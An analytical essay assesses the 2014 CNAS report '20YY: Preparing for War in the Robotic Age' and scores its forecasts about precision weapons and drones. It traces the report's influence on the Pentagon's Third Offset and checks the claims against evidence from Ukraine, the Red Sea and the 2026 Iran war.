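# The 2014 report "20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age" and how its forecast has held up

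## What the report forecast and how it can be checked

On 22 January 2014 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defence policy, published *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*. It was written by Robert O. Work, the center's chief executive and a former Under Secretary of the Navy, and Shawn Brimley, its director of studies, who had worked on strategic planning at the National Security Council. *20YY* (Work and Brimley 2014) forecast two changes, the second growing out of the first. Precision weapons, in which the United States had held a near-monopoly since the end of the Cold War, would spread to its rivals. Uncrewed ("unmanned" in the report) and increasingly autonomous machines would then become central to combat for the United States and everyone else. Work and Brimley called this second stage the "20YY regime" and deliberately left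 the year blank. Work returned to the Pentagon that May as deputy secretary of defense and helped shape the response to the changes he had forecast.

Budget pressure explains much of the report's timing. A week later, in an article also titled *20YY*, Scharre and Brimley (2014) described the end of two wars, in Iraq and Afghanistan, and a sharp drop in defence spending. Paul Scharre ran the CNAS project that the report launched. According to the figures Work and Brimley cite, the cost of each active-duty service member rose 57 per cent between 2001 and 2012, and personnel could absorb 46 per cent of the Pentagon's budget by 2021 even if that growth slowed to its historical rate. New crewed aircraft, ships and vehicles also cost far more than the ones they replaced. Work and Brimley concluded that the American force would shrink, and they looked to machines to make up for the lost numbers.

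### From massed fire to precision weapons

"20YY" bases most of its argument on history. It uses "war-fighting regime" to mean the set of weapons, tactics and organisations that defines how armies fight in a given period. In the older regime, most of what soldiers threw, fired or dropped missed its target, and accuracy fell with distance. Commanders made up for this with mass, concentrating hundreds of guns or aircraft and thousands of projectiles where they wanted an effect.

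Guided munitions, which correct their course after launch, were first used in combat in 1943. That year, German submarines fired homing torpedoes at two Allied convoys, and German bombers sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with radio-controlled glide bombs. A weapon that homes on its target does not lose accuracy with range as an unguided one does, so a small force could strike from a distance without gathering in one place first.

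*Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts 2007), the history that *20YY* relies on most, describes American attacks on the Thanh Hoa Bridge in North Vietnam. Between 1965 and 1968, American aircraft flew about 870 sorties against the bridge and lost eleven planes without bringing down a span. On 13 May 1972, fourteen F-4 fighters attacked it with 24 laser-guided bombs and 48 unguided ones and knocked a span off its abutment.

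The same change shows up in a chart of American bombing accuracy that Work and Brimley print. It uses circular error probable, or CEP, the radius around the aim point within which half the bombs fall. Suppose that each bomb's error is independent of the others, that the errors centre on the aim point, and that they follow a bell curve equally wide in every direction. The chance that one bomb lands more than *r* feet away is then (1/2) raised to the power (r/CEP)². If *r* equals the CEP, that comes to one half, as the definition requires. The chance that *n* bombs all land outside the circle is the same expression with the exponent multiplied by *n*. It falls to one half when

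n = (CEP/r)².

If a bomb must land within 30 feet of a target to destroy it, an even chance of at least one hit takes (3,300/30)², or 12,100, bombs at the Second World War CEP of 3,300 feet. At Vietnam's 400 feet, it takes about 178. A 90 per cent chance takes about 3.3 times as many, or roughly 40,000 bombs at the Second World War CEP. At 5 feet, the accuracy that the chart shows for future weapons, a single bomb is almost certain to land within 30 feet of the target.

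This calculation is idealised, but planners did work this way. Watts describes a 1939 Army Air Corps manual with charts that showed how many bombs were needed for at least one hit. The calculation makes guided weapons look better than they are, because it leaves out faults, bad target coordinates and enemy interference. Of the 1,601 large laser-guided bombs that the US Air Force dropped in Southeast Asia in 1969, 61 per cent scored direct hits and about 15 per cent failed to guide at all.

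Work and Brimley write that about 30 per cent of the air-to-ground weapons used against Serbian forces in 1999 were guided, but their chart gives 69 per cent and they do not explain the difference. Watts, their source for the lower figure, calls the 1999 data the least accurate for the four campaigns he compares. The lower figure also fits the report's account better, since Work and Brimley put the guided share at nearly 65 per cent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By either figure, the share had risen steeply from 9 per cent in the 1991 Gulf War.

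Guided munitions need precise target locations, so they developed alongside battle networks, the linked sensors, command posts and weapons that find targets and direct fire at them. The report's first example of a battle network comes from the Battle of Britain in 1940. Radar stations and human spotters watched for German bombers, operations centres shared this information by radio and buried telephone cable, and fighters and anti-aircraft guns acted on it. The attackers lost the advantage of surprise, but British fighters still had to mass against the bombers because their machine guns fired unguided rounds.

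By the mid-1980s, Soviet theorists had concluded that long-range guided weapons linked to wide-area sensors could be as destructive as tactical nuclear weapons. The Gulf War seemed to prove them right. A coalition with precision weapons and networks defeated an Iraqi army built for massed, unguided fire. Fewer than one in ten American munitions were guided, but Work and Brimley treat the campaign as the "defining battle" of this new kind of warfare.

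Some of America's opponents adapted by hiding, some by seeking nuclear weapons, and others by avoiding open battle and fighting long insurgencies. The richer ones began copying the American system. According to "20YY", by 2014 Chinese ballistic missiles could reach US bases across East Asia, and Iran was passing increasingly sophisticated guided weapons to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. "20YY" also said that irregular fighters could make a simple guided munition by packing a small commercial drone with explosives.

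### The 20XX war games

The name "20YY" comes from Future Warfare 20XX, a series of war games sponsored between 1995 and 2000 by the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon office that studies long-term military competition. Vickers and Martinage (2001) report nine major games in *Future Warfare 20XX Wargame Series*. Mid-ranking officers, mostly American, fought a "large peer competitor" modelled on a rising China, in scenarios set in Siberia, Kazakhstan and Indonesia. Robert Work observed and took part in games of this kind for several years.

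The game's designers left the year open to avoid arguing over dates, but told readers to assume roughly 2025 to 2030. They set the game in a world where precision warfare had fully matured on both sides. Uncrewed combat aircraft circled overhead to support ground troops, and bird-sized drones scouted ahead. In the heaviest American ground unit, only one in four combat vehicles had a crew, and short-range artillery had largely disappeared.

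Vickers and Martinage list the dominance of attack over defence among three assumptions that the designers of these games fixed in advance and held constant throughout, and they warn that it might prove wrong. Work and Brimley misdescribe this assumption as something that players and observers "concluded" by the end of the series. The games could not confirm an assumption built into their rules, which limits how far the forecast can rely on them.

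A better argument for the point, which Watts credits to Work himself, is that once a precise shot costs no more at long range than at short range, an attacker can pick a spot and fire a salvo big enough to swamp any defence there. That condition did not hold in 2007, when a Tomahawk cruise missile cost about $1.98 million on average, some sixty times as much as a satellite-guided bomb, which an aircraft had to carry close to the target. The development to look for is therefore cheap precision at long range.

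### Four trends and seven claims

The forecast starts from four trends. First, precision weapons are spreading, which makes battlefields deadlier. Second, deadlier battlefields and the rising cost of people and crewed machines leave the United States with a force that is excellent but perhaps too small. Third, computing, robotics and new manufacturing methods are making uncrewed systems more capable and cheaper for what they do. Fourth, the size of a force starts to matter again, and because people are expensive, the additions are machines. Work and Brimley suppose that these trends together may set off a new revolution in warfare.

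Seven claims in the report are concrete enough to check.

1. Precision weapons will spread to states and non-state groups and wear away the American advantage. The authors expected US interventions of every kind to become costlier as a result.

2. Attack will stay cheaper than defence unless new weapons change the price. The measure is the cost-exchange ratio: what a defender spends to stop a weapon, divided by what the attacker spent on it. Firing two interceptors at $10 million to $15 million each against every incoming ballistic missile is, the authors say, a losing proposition over time. They hoped that lasers, electromagnetic rail guns and high-powered microwaves, with their low cost per shot, might redress the balance.

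3. Mass will return in the form of cheap, expendable uncrewed systems. An expensive crewed aircraft survives by being hard to hit. A swarm survives because it can lose many members and carry on, so its makers can build each machine to be lost.

4. Commercial technology will lead. The state paid for stealth and satellite navigation, whereas consumer and business markets drive computing, artificial intelligence and miniaturisation. Any country can buy into those, and so somebody other than the United States may move first.

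5. Protected communications will ease worries about control links. Critics of drones already pointed out that jamming could cut a machine off from its operator. The authors expected better satellites, laser links and cheap terminals to remove much of the problem, and thought that short-range links would hold a swarm together under even the heaviest jamming.

6. Autonomy will grow until cooperating swarms lead the fight. Machines would manoeuvre, jam and deceive by themselves and report targets to people, who would keep "mission-level control" and authorise lethal attacks. The authors expected human judgment to keep its edge in ambiguous situations for some time, and thought the winners would be those who best combined people and machines.

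7. Robots will make up for scarce people, and small states will gain power beyond their population. Even by a low estimate of 2.8 soldiers per 1,000 residents, policing a fairly calm country of 20 million takes 56,000 troops, which a shrunken US Army and Marine Corps would struggle to sustain. Mixed units of people and machines might help. Singapore, Qatar and Bahrain are among the small states the authors name as possible gainers.

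"20YY" described direct war between advanced states as fairly unlikely because of nuclear weapons. It forecast that small arms would still kill more people than guided munitions in the irregular conflicts that remained.

### Early reception

The first readers found the report interesting but rather thin on what to do. Weisgerber (2014), in *Think Tank*, covered the launch for the trade paper *Defense News* mainly as a budget story. He noted that the Army alone faced possible cuts of more than 100,000 troops and that two of its generals had recently talked of replacing soldiers with robots. Two days later, the law professor Matthew Waxman (2014), in *CNAS Report on War in the Robotic Age*, wrote that he thought claim 4 helped to show why a treaty banning autonomous weapons would fail, since private industry was developing the underlying technology for peaceful reasons. He also wanted more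 policy recommendations.

Safranski, a blogger who liked the report, raised the sharpest objections to it in *Thoughts on CNAS "Preparing for War in the Robotic Age"*. He asked what happens to an army built around robots if an opponent suddenly finds an effective countermeasure. He doubted that American procurement could buy cheap robots quickly, especially where they threatened profitable older programmes. He also thought the report had underplayed the choice states would face between many simple machines and fewer sophisticated ones.

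### Scoring a forecast with no date

"20YY" does not say when the robotic regime will arrive. According to CNAS (2014), the year was left blank because the regime would take time to evolve, and to avoid an argument about the date. That is reasonable in a planning document that advises readers to start preparing now, but it means the forecast cannot be proved wrong, because a regime that has not arrived by a given year could still arrive later.

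The report's wording also becomes more certain as it goes on. Work and Brimley start from the premise that the next several decades "may" bring discontinuous change, but by the middle of the report the new regime is "no longer a matter of if, but only a matter of when". Brimley and Scharre are firmer still in the newspaper-length version, *Time to Get Ready for War in the Robotic Age*. They write that the robotics revolution "will happen" and that mass "becomes dominant", whereas the report presents the re-emergence of quantity only as a possibility. It is fairer to score the forecast on the report's own wording.

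The report does give some loose indications of timing. The 20XX games were set in 2025 to 2030, in a world of fully mature precision warfare, and 20YY expected the robotic regime to follow soon after. It also expected that regime to develop far faster than precision warfare, which by its account took 48 years to get from the first guided weapons in 1943 to the Gulf War. By late 2026, then, the first stage should be obvious and the second at least under way. The report never committed to that timing, so it can serve only as a benchmark.

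It is harder to decide what counts as a new regime. A drone that flies into a tank and explodes is both a guided munition and an uncrewed system. Watts made a similar observation about the Sidewinder, an air-to-air missile that needs no human help once a pilot has fired it. He expected weapons with more autonomy to reinforce the existing regime and thought lasers were more likely to start a new one. If he is right, a battlefield full of small, precise drones would confirm claim 1 and probably claim 3, but would not settle whether one way of war had replaced another. This is a good reason to judge the claims separately, on conditions like these.

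| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Precision spreads | Poorer states and armed groups hit chosen targets at long range, and US forces lose safety or freedom of movement they used to have | Guided weapons stay with a few rich states, or US forces operate as freely as before against opponents who own them |
| 2. Attack is cheaper | Defenders regularly outspend attackers and run short of interceptors | Guns, cheap interceptors or jamming reverse the ratio without any help from lasers, rail guns or microwaves |
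| 3. Mass returns | Armies use up cheap uncrewed weapons by the thousand, and these cause a large share of losses | Artillery and crewed aircraft still do most of the damage, or a few costly weapons decide the fighting |
| 4. Commerce leads | Forces other than America's are first to field weapons built from civilian technology at scale | State laboratories and US programmes supply the systems that matter |
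| 5. Links hold | Operators keep control by radio or satellite through heavy jamming | Jamming defeats a large share of drones, and users turn to cables or onboard guidance to escape it |
| 6. Swarms lead | Machines coordinate with one another while a person sets the mission | Each drone still needs its own pilot, however many fly, and autonomy covers only parts of the flight |
| 7. Robots replace people | A smaller force with machines holds off a larger one over time, or small states gain unusual military weight | Infantry shortages still decide outcomes, or the larger country simply builds more drones as well |

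Claim 2 allows for an exception. 20YY raises the possibility that lasers will become cheap and effective enough to favour the defender, so that outcome would not refute the claim. If a simpler technology gave the defender the advantage, it would count against the claim, because 20YY did not foresee it.

Wars fought without American forces can test claims 2 to 6 fairly directly, because prices, jamming and the number of pilots per drone do not depend on whose army is involved. They are only partial evidence about American power. Neither side has the stealth aircraft, submarines and worldwide sensor network that the United States would bring, so a stalemate between two other armies does not show that American forces would get stuck too. Watts pointed out in 2007 that the US military had yet to fight anyone with comparable guided weapons and targeting networks. Testing the second half of claim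 1, the erosion of the American edge, requires evidence from fighting in which an opponent fires on American ships, bases and aircraft.

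## What the report contributed to the Third Offset

Robert Work became deputy secretary of defense on 1 May 2014, just over three months after CNAS published his forecast. He used the job to launch the Third Offset, an effort to regain a military edge over China and Russia through new technology, concepts and organisation. Work said the effort rested on advances in artificial intelligence and autonomy that would let people and machines fight as teams, according to Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016).

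The name refers to two earlier periods in which the United States used technology to make up for the Soviet Union's larger forces. In the 1950s it relied on nuclear weapons to deter an invasion of Western Europe, where the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground forces as the Americans and their main allies. The American nuclear threat became less credible as the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew. From the mid-1970s the Pentagon turned to stealth and guided munitions, which were supposed to destroy the second wave of an invading army before it reached the front.

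*A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), which the RAND Corporation wrote for the Pentagon's history office, is the fullest account of the Third Offset. It notes that nobody in the Eisenhower administration spoke of a "First Offset". The Soviets never invaded, so nobody knows whether the First or Second Offset would have stopped an invasion.

### How the effort ran

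In June 2014 Work and two aides, Greg Grant and Ylli Bajraktari, drew up five lines of effort. The first was to treat China and Russia as competitors. The others covered new operating concepts, new technology, war games, and which weapons to reveal as a deterrent or keep secret for a war. On 15 November Chuck Hagel, the defense secretary, announced a Defense Innovation Initiative that he expected to develop into a third offset strategy.

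Hagel put Work in charge of a steering group, the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel. Every quarter it brought together 15 to 20 senior people from the armed services, the regional commands and the intelligence agencies. A more junior group called the Breakfast Club met twice a month at 8.30 a.m. to prepare the panel's papers. Bajraktari recalled that about a third of its members believed in the project at first, a third came because they were ordered to, and a third were curious sceptics.

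Work liked to use war games because he thought officers would discover the need for new weapons by playing them. In February 2015 he complained in a memo that the Pentagon's ability to test ideas this way had atrophied. Work and General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, moved some of the services' war-gaming money into a central fund. Anyone who wanted a share had to post preliminary findings in a common archive.

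Ashton Carter, who succeeded Hagel in February 2015, proposed an office in Silicon Valley that April. The Defense Innovation Unit–Experimental, or DIUx, opened in Mountain View, California, but started poorly. In May 2016 Carter replaced its director with Raj Shah, who came from a cybersecurity firm. Shah said that DIUx then took an average of 60 days to go from a request for proposals to a contract. One customer was the Navy SEALs, whose first man into a building on a raid tended to get wounded or killed. Under a contract worth $1.5 million, five engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built them a small drone that could fly into a room, map it with laser light and show where people were. Shah told the RAND researchers that the drone mattered less than showing the Pentagon it could buy things this way.

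In April 2017, near the end of the Third Offset, Work set up its best-known project, Project Maven, to show what machine learning could do for intelligence. Maven's first task was to sort through the vast amount of drone video that American forces were collecting over Iraq and Syria in the war against the Islamic State.

Work left office that July. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired the steering panel only once, and the panel last met in mid-2018. James Mattis, by then defense secretary, agreed with much of the Third Offset but told Selva it was a way of getting new capabilities, not a strategy.

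### Ideas that reappear

Much of this resembles the 2014 report, which also started from the loss of America's lead in precision weapons. In December 2015, Work told a CNAS audience that at least two large states were spending heavily to reach rough parity in guided munitions, and that Iran and Hezbollah could use the same technology (*Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, 2015). He also shared the report's concern with the cost of defending against missile salvos. In London in September 2015, according to Defense News, he called for "raid breaking technologies", cheaper ways of stopping a salvo. He listed lasers and rail guns, as the report had, and added very fast projectiles that ordinary powder guns could fire.

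The report's argument that commercial firms would lead is also the reasoning behind DIUx. Silicon Valley companies sold to a global market and had little reason to build special products for one military customer, so the Pentagon had to become easier to work with.

The clearest trace of the report in the Third Offset is a passage about chess. Citing the economist Tyler Cowen's book *Average Is Over*, Work and Brimley observed that the most successful chess players were teams of people and machines. They called the game "free play" chess and predicted that whoever mastered "free play" combat would dominate the battlefield. In April 2015 Work told the Army War College that the Third Offset would revolve around "free-play combat" and cited the same book, according to the Pentagon news story *Work Details the Future of War at Army Defense College*. The game is usually called freestyle chess,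 and Work used that name in London five months later. The unusual wording makes it fairly certain that this part of the April speech came from the report, or at least from whatever notes Work had used to write it.

According to Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army*, Work told the Reagan National Defense Forum in November 2015 about a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three personal computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers. One tournament is weak evidence for a theory of war, and chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Work also argued that automated systems learn from old data, while a thinking enemy keeps changing its strategy. He made an exception for defending against cyber attacks and incoming missiles, where a human would be too slow to help.

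Work's November speech also put less emphasis on the report's case for cheap mass, in which people would direct swarms of expendable machines. His best example of a human-machine team already in service was the F-35, a very expensive crewed fighter whose computers combine sensor data and display it on the pilot's helmet. He did pass on a suggestion that a pilot might direct four uncrewed wingmen, using a few knobs to set their tasks, but Paul Scharre of CNAS noted that most of Work's remarks were about machines helping people to think.

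### Where the other ideas came from

Many of the ideas that the report and the Third Offset share are older than both. In his December 2015 speech, Work credited the warning about precision weapons to Andrew Marshall, the long-serving head of the Office of Net Assessment, who had made it in 1993. Michael Vickers wrote the paper behind the 20XX war games for Marshall's office that year. The CIA had already gone to Silicon Valley to find useful technology, setting up a venture capital firm called In-Q-Tel in 1999. DIUx borrowed from In-Q-Tel but gave companies contracts instead of taking stakes in them.

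Carter had also founded the Strategic Capabilities Office in 2012, before Work returned to the Pentagon and two years before the report. Its job was to find new uses for weapons the military already had. It adapted the SM-6, an anti-aircraft missile, so that it could also sink ships, and it worked on swarms of very small drones. The Third Offset helped the office grow, and its budget rose from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016.

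The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, had a large influence on the Third Offset's technical content. Gentile and colleagues write that its study of autonomy "indelibly shaped" Work's thinking and persuaded him that autonomy would be a key part of any new offset, perhaps the most important. The board published the study in June 2016, so it cannot explain why Work backed autonomy in the 2014 report, but it gave him expert support for that view. He still conceded in the December 2015 speech that the board's members could not prove their belief that artificial intelligence had reached an "inflection point".

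Work told the RAND researchers that he got the term "offset" from Paul Kaminski, who had played a leading part in developing stealth. Kaminski described the two Cold War offsets in a talk posted on YouTube on 22 January 2014, the day CNAS published *20YY*. But the report already refers to "America's technological offset strategy" against the Soviet Union, and one of its endnotes describes the Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program, the 1970s study that had pointed the Pentagon towards precision weapons and that Work revived in 2014. So Work's memory seems to be slightly off. Kaminski probably gave him the longer history, in which nuclear weapons were an earlier use of the same strategy, and with it the idea of a third offset.

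Work had also been making parts of the argument for years. In 2007 and 2008, he and Thomas Ehrhard published studies in favour of carrier-based uncrewed combat aircraft. At his Senate confirmation hearing for under secretary of the Navy, he said the country was "on the cusp of a revolution in unmanned technologies".

### The report or its author

The strongest claim for the report comes from CNAS, which published it. In her foreword to another CNAS study, *Building the Future Force* (Brimley, Hendrix and colleagues, 2018), CNAS co-founder Michèle Flournoy calls *20YY* the "intellectual foundation" of the Third Offset. She was writing a tribute to Shawn Brimley, who had died that January. According to the study's more careful main text, two insights defined Work's approach in office. It credits the first, about precision weapons, to Vickers and only the second, about robotic warfare, to Work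 and Brimley.

Gentile and colleagues come fairly close to Flournoy's view. They write that the report's last section can "in many ways" stand as a summary of the Third Offset, and that Work had a relatively clear idea of what he wanted by the time he took office. But the section's accuracy as a summary doesn't show that the report influenced the Third Offset. Their history also relies heavily on interviews with participants, because most of the documents are on hard drives and servers that are hard to access. They acknowledge this and warn readers that the history is not an audit. Their interviewees included Work and several of his aides, who had obvious reasons to remember the effort as coherent and successful.

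Two later citations are weak evidence that the report itself had some influence. *The Third Offset Strategy* (Brimley, 2014), testimony to Congress in December 2014, cites the report, but Brimley was its co-author. A better example is a National Defense University study of robotics and autonomous systems (2017), which quotes the report's central prediction.

Neither shows that the report changed a decision.

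Work's appointment clearly mattered more than the report, which would probably have remained one think-tank paper among many if he had not got the job. Officials attended the first panel meetings mainly because the deputy secretary and the vice chairman were leading them, and the panel declined after Work left. Other senior people, including Carter and Admiral James Winnefeld, Selva's predecessor as vice chairman, were already moving in the same direction. The Third Offset would probably have looked much the same if Work had taken the job without writing the report. Writing it may have helped him put his ideas in order, and he later said that his year at CNAS had given him the distance from the Pentagon that he needed.

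### Slogan or success

Many people in the Pentagon, including colleagues of Selva's by his account, saw the Third Offset as a repeat of earlier campaigns. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Pentagon leaders had promoted a "Revolution in Military Affairs" and then "Transformation", both of which promised that new technology would remake war. One of Hagel's aides said that some leaders planned to wait for the Third Offset to pass. Work later thought he should have kept the duller name, Defense Innovation Initiative, because it might have provoked less opposition.

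The term "Third Offset" was also ambiguous. Work often said that artificial intelligence and autonomy would provide the new advantage. At other times, he and his allies said that the particular technologies did not matter much as long as the military found new ways to use them. The second version is harder to dispute, but also hard to distinguish from a general wish to innovate.

The armed services had a more practical objection. They wanted to keep their existing brigades, squadrons and ships, and feared these would be cut to pay for new technology. Work thought they cared too much about the size of the force and too little about what it could do. Jim McCarthy, a retired officer who worked on the Navy's budget priorities, said the Navy accepted the need to modernise and was already developing uncrewed vessels and long-range missiles. But he said it also had to keep its current fleet running,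 which left little money for a redesign unless it gave up some of its missions.

Gentile and colleagues judged the Third Offset by three measures. The first was whether it offset Chinese and Russian capabilities. They thought it was too early to say, though it had not done so by the time it wound down. They also doubted whether any of the technology then in development would ever have the effect that stealth and precision weapons had.

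The RAND researchers count the second measure, influence on the 2018 National Defense Strategy, as a success. The strategy made competition between states, not terrorism, the main concern of American defence policy, and it named artificial intelligence and autonomy among the important technologies. Elbridge Colby, who helped to run strategy at the Pentagon, told the researchers it could not have existed without the Third Offset. Colby was not a neutral source, since he had been a fellow at CNAS and Work called him a good friend in the December 2015 speech. The researchers admit that nobody can show a direct link. Russia's seizure of Crimea and China's building of islands in the South China Sea would have pushed any administration towards similar conclusions.

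This success is also weaker evidence of *20YY*'s contribution than it seems. Participants were proudest of getting the government to call China and Russia competitors, which the Obama White House had resisted. *20YY* discussed Chinese missiles, but it was a forecast about technology.

RAND also finds success on the third measure, cooperation with Silicon Valley. DIUx became permanent in August 2018 and dropped "Experimental" from its name. But Google, which was working on Project Maven, became reluctant to continue after its employees protested in 2018 against taking part in "the business of war". This set back a strategy that depended on civilian firms. Maven continued without Google and has had the most visible military use of anything Work started. American forces used it in the 2026 war on Iran.

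### The budget squeeze and the drones

The report's only projection with a date was that personnel could take 46 per cent of the defence budget by fiscal 2021. The figure came from *Looking Beyond the Fog Bank* (Harrison, 2013), a budget paper from the think tank that had employed Work before he joined the Navy department. Todd Harrison counted pay and benefits for active and reserve forces and the military health programme, but left out war funding. By his count, the share was 34 per cent in 2012.

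He assumed that the cost of each service member would grow by 2.6 per cent a year above inflation, that the force would shrink no further than planned, and that legal caps would hold the Pentagon's budget to $563 billion. (His footnote dates that budget to 2012, apparently a slip for 2021.) The projected 46 per cent would then be about $259 billion.

The actual share was far lower. In the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2021, the same categories came to roughly $190 billion out of about $636 billion, or 30 per cent. The budget condition had not held, because the Trump administration raised defence spending from fiscal 2017 to 2020, as Cancian notes in *Military Forces in FY 2021*. But most of the error came from personnel costs, which grew much more slowly than Harrison had assumed. Even out of a budget of $563 billion, $190 billion would have been 34 per cent, the same share as in 2012.

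Harrison had offered the figure as a warning of what would happen without reform, and he proposed changing military pay, closing bases and shrinking the civilian workforce. Work and Brimley used it in their argument for machines. The Pentagon was not forced by the budget squeeze they expected to replace people with cheap robots, and it bought few of them during the Third Offset. Carter favored small investments that got more out of existing weapons.

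Large orders for cheap drones came later, after the war in Ukraine had shown what such weapons could do. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines within two years to counter China's advantage in numbers. The permanent successor to DIUx ran much of the programme, which had delivered hundreds of machines by the August 2025 deadline. In July 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told the services to treat small drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft, and in December he set a target of hundreds of thousands by 2027. These plans are much closer to the large numbers of expendable machines that Work and Brimley described in 2014 than anything the Pentagon bought while Work was there.

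## Did precision weapons spread and erode the American advantage?

The Pentagon placed large orders for cheap drones years after other armed forces had begun using them. In 2019 the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, attacked Saudi Arabia with the Shahed, an Iranian one-way attack drone. The small propeller-driven aircraft carries a warhead hundreds of miles to coordinates set before launch. Russia received its first shipment in August 2022 and later agreed a $1.75 billion deal to build its own version, the Geran, according to *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. China unveiled a copy in 2024, and American forces first used theirs in the 2026 war on Iran. Work and Brimley wrote mostly about technology spreading from the United States to its rivals, but the United States copied this design from a rival.

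### Long-range attacks in Ukraine and at sea

Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in 2025, according to Just Security. Many were decoys. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counted 5,131 launches that December, of which 3,065 were strike drones. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* estimated that only 15 to 20 per cent of Shaheds hit anything in 2025.

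Missiles are scarcer than drones but do more damage. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, counted 253 cruise missiles and 123 ballistic missiles fired at civilian targets in July 2026, the highest monthly total of the war, along with 4,861 long-range drones. By his figures, which draw on Ukrainian air force reports, Ukraine stopped 87 per cent of the drones, 68 per cent of the cruise missiles and 28 per cent of the ballistic missiles. Roughly 640 drones and 170 missiles got through. Welsch attributes only 28 per cent of that month's destruction to drones.

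Ukraine had few long-range weapons when Russia invaded in 2022. By the summer of 2026, its security service claimed at least 100 hits on important targets inside Russia in a 40-day campaign. Welsch adds that from 18 July Ukraine struck at least 20 sites belonging to Wildberries, a Russian online retailer, and destroyed goods worth more than €2 billion by the end of the month.

At sea, Ukraine did something similar with almost no navy. In April 2022 it sank the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, by its own account with two Neptune anti-ship missiles. It then turned to sea drones, fast uncrewed boats packed with explosives, and said they sank the missile boat *Ivanovets* in February 2024. Russia moved most of its larger ships from Crimea to Novorossiysk, farther east. The historian Eliot Cohen, writing in Jones and Daniels' *War and the Modern Battlefield* (2025), puts the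 fleet's losses above 30 per cent and credits uncrewed vessels with stopping it. In November 2025 Ukraine extended the campaign to two oil tankers that were helping Russia evade sanctions, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 29, 2025* (2025).

The Houthis are the best example of an armed group with precision weapons. Between November 2023 and July 2025 they attacked more than 100 merchant ships in and around the Red Sea and sank four. Many shipping companies sent their vessels round the Cape of Good Hope, and the International Monetary Fund reported that trade through the Suez Canal fell by half in the first two months of 2024. The US Navy kept operating in the area, and no Houthi weapon is known to have hit an American warship. But Vice Admiral Brendan McLane said in January 2025 that the navy had used about 200 SM-2 and SM-6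 missiles against the Houthis. An American bombing campaign that spring ended in a truce covering American ships, and the Houthis sank two of the four merchant ships in July, after the truce.

The first half of claim 1, that precision weapons would spread, is therefore about as well supported as a forecast can be. The Houthi attacks in the Red Sea are weaker evidence for the second half, that the American advantage would erode, because they did far more harm to commercial shipping than to the US Navy.

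### American losses in the Iran war

Work and Brimley thought American forces might have to fight for access to a region "in ways not seen since World War II". The war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 is the closest thing to a test so far. Iran answered the American and Israeli attack with salvos of missiles and drones against American bases and the Gulf states.

In the first 96 hours the American-led coalition used about 5,197 munitions, which will cost $10 billion to $16 billion to replace, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Over 5000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026). By 10 March the coalition had lost an early-warning radar in Qatar and several radars belonging to THAAD, an American system for stopping ballistic missiles. On 1 March, during heavy Iranian fire, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake, the Jerusalem Post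 reported.

None of this stopped the American attack. Three weeks in, American forces were striking 300 to 500 targets a day, mostly with cheap short-range munitions, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Aircraft have to fly fairly close to their targets to use these munitions, so Iran's air defences cannot have been keeping many aircraft away. Iranian launches had dropped rapidly after the first four days. Park wrote in July, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, that Iran had caused casualties and extensive damage to bases but had not diminished American operations.

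The supply of interceptors fell much more. The United States had 2,330 of the newest Patriot interceptors before the war and used between 1,060 and 1,430 of them in the first 39 days, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Those used cost $3.9 million each, or $4.1 billion to $5.6 billion in total, and a new one takes about three and a half years to deliver. A ceasefire in June soon collapsed. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that by late July Park and his colleague Mark Cancian estimated that 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors remained, about a third of the pre-war stock, along with 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors out of 452.

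The war supports the report's prediction that interventions would become costlier, but gives much weaker support to the idea that American forces would lose their freedom to act. In August 2026, analysts told ABC News (*Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says*) that the United States could still escalate to full-scale war with Iran if it wanted to. But Park warned that the United States would be less ready for a war with China for some years because of the munitions it had spent. China has far more missiles than Iran, which Work and Brimley called a second-tier state, and nobody has tested American bases against a salvo as large as China could fire.

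Other countries had less room for error. The Gulf states reported stopping 80 to 90 per cent of what Iran fired, but the rest damaged their energy facilities. According to the Jerusalem Post, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, estimated early in the war that Bahrain might have used 87 per cent of its Patriot interceptors, and the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait about 75 per cent of theirs.

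Ukraine relied on the same interceptors. Its success rate against ballistic missiles averaged 37 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and fell to 17 per cent in April, and Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation thought the Iran war was the likely cause. By August some European governments were keeping missiles they might need themselves, according to Reuters' *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026). A defence official called the shortage of American interceptors in Europe "beyond critical" in Arab News' *US Patriot missile stocks in Europe are 'beyond critical'* (2026). An opponent that cannot keep American aircraft away can still weaken America's allies on another continent by using up the interceptors they share.

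### Unguided shells and jammed guidance

Work and Brimley argued that guided weapons would let armies fight with far less ammunition. But Russia and Ukraine still fired unguided shells in enormous numbers. Cohen writes that in 2022 American factories made only slightly more 155-millimetre shells in a month than Ukraine fired in a day, and that Russia fired considerably more than Ukraine.

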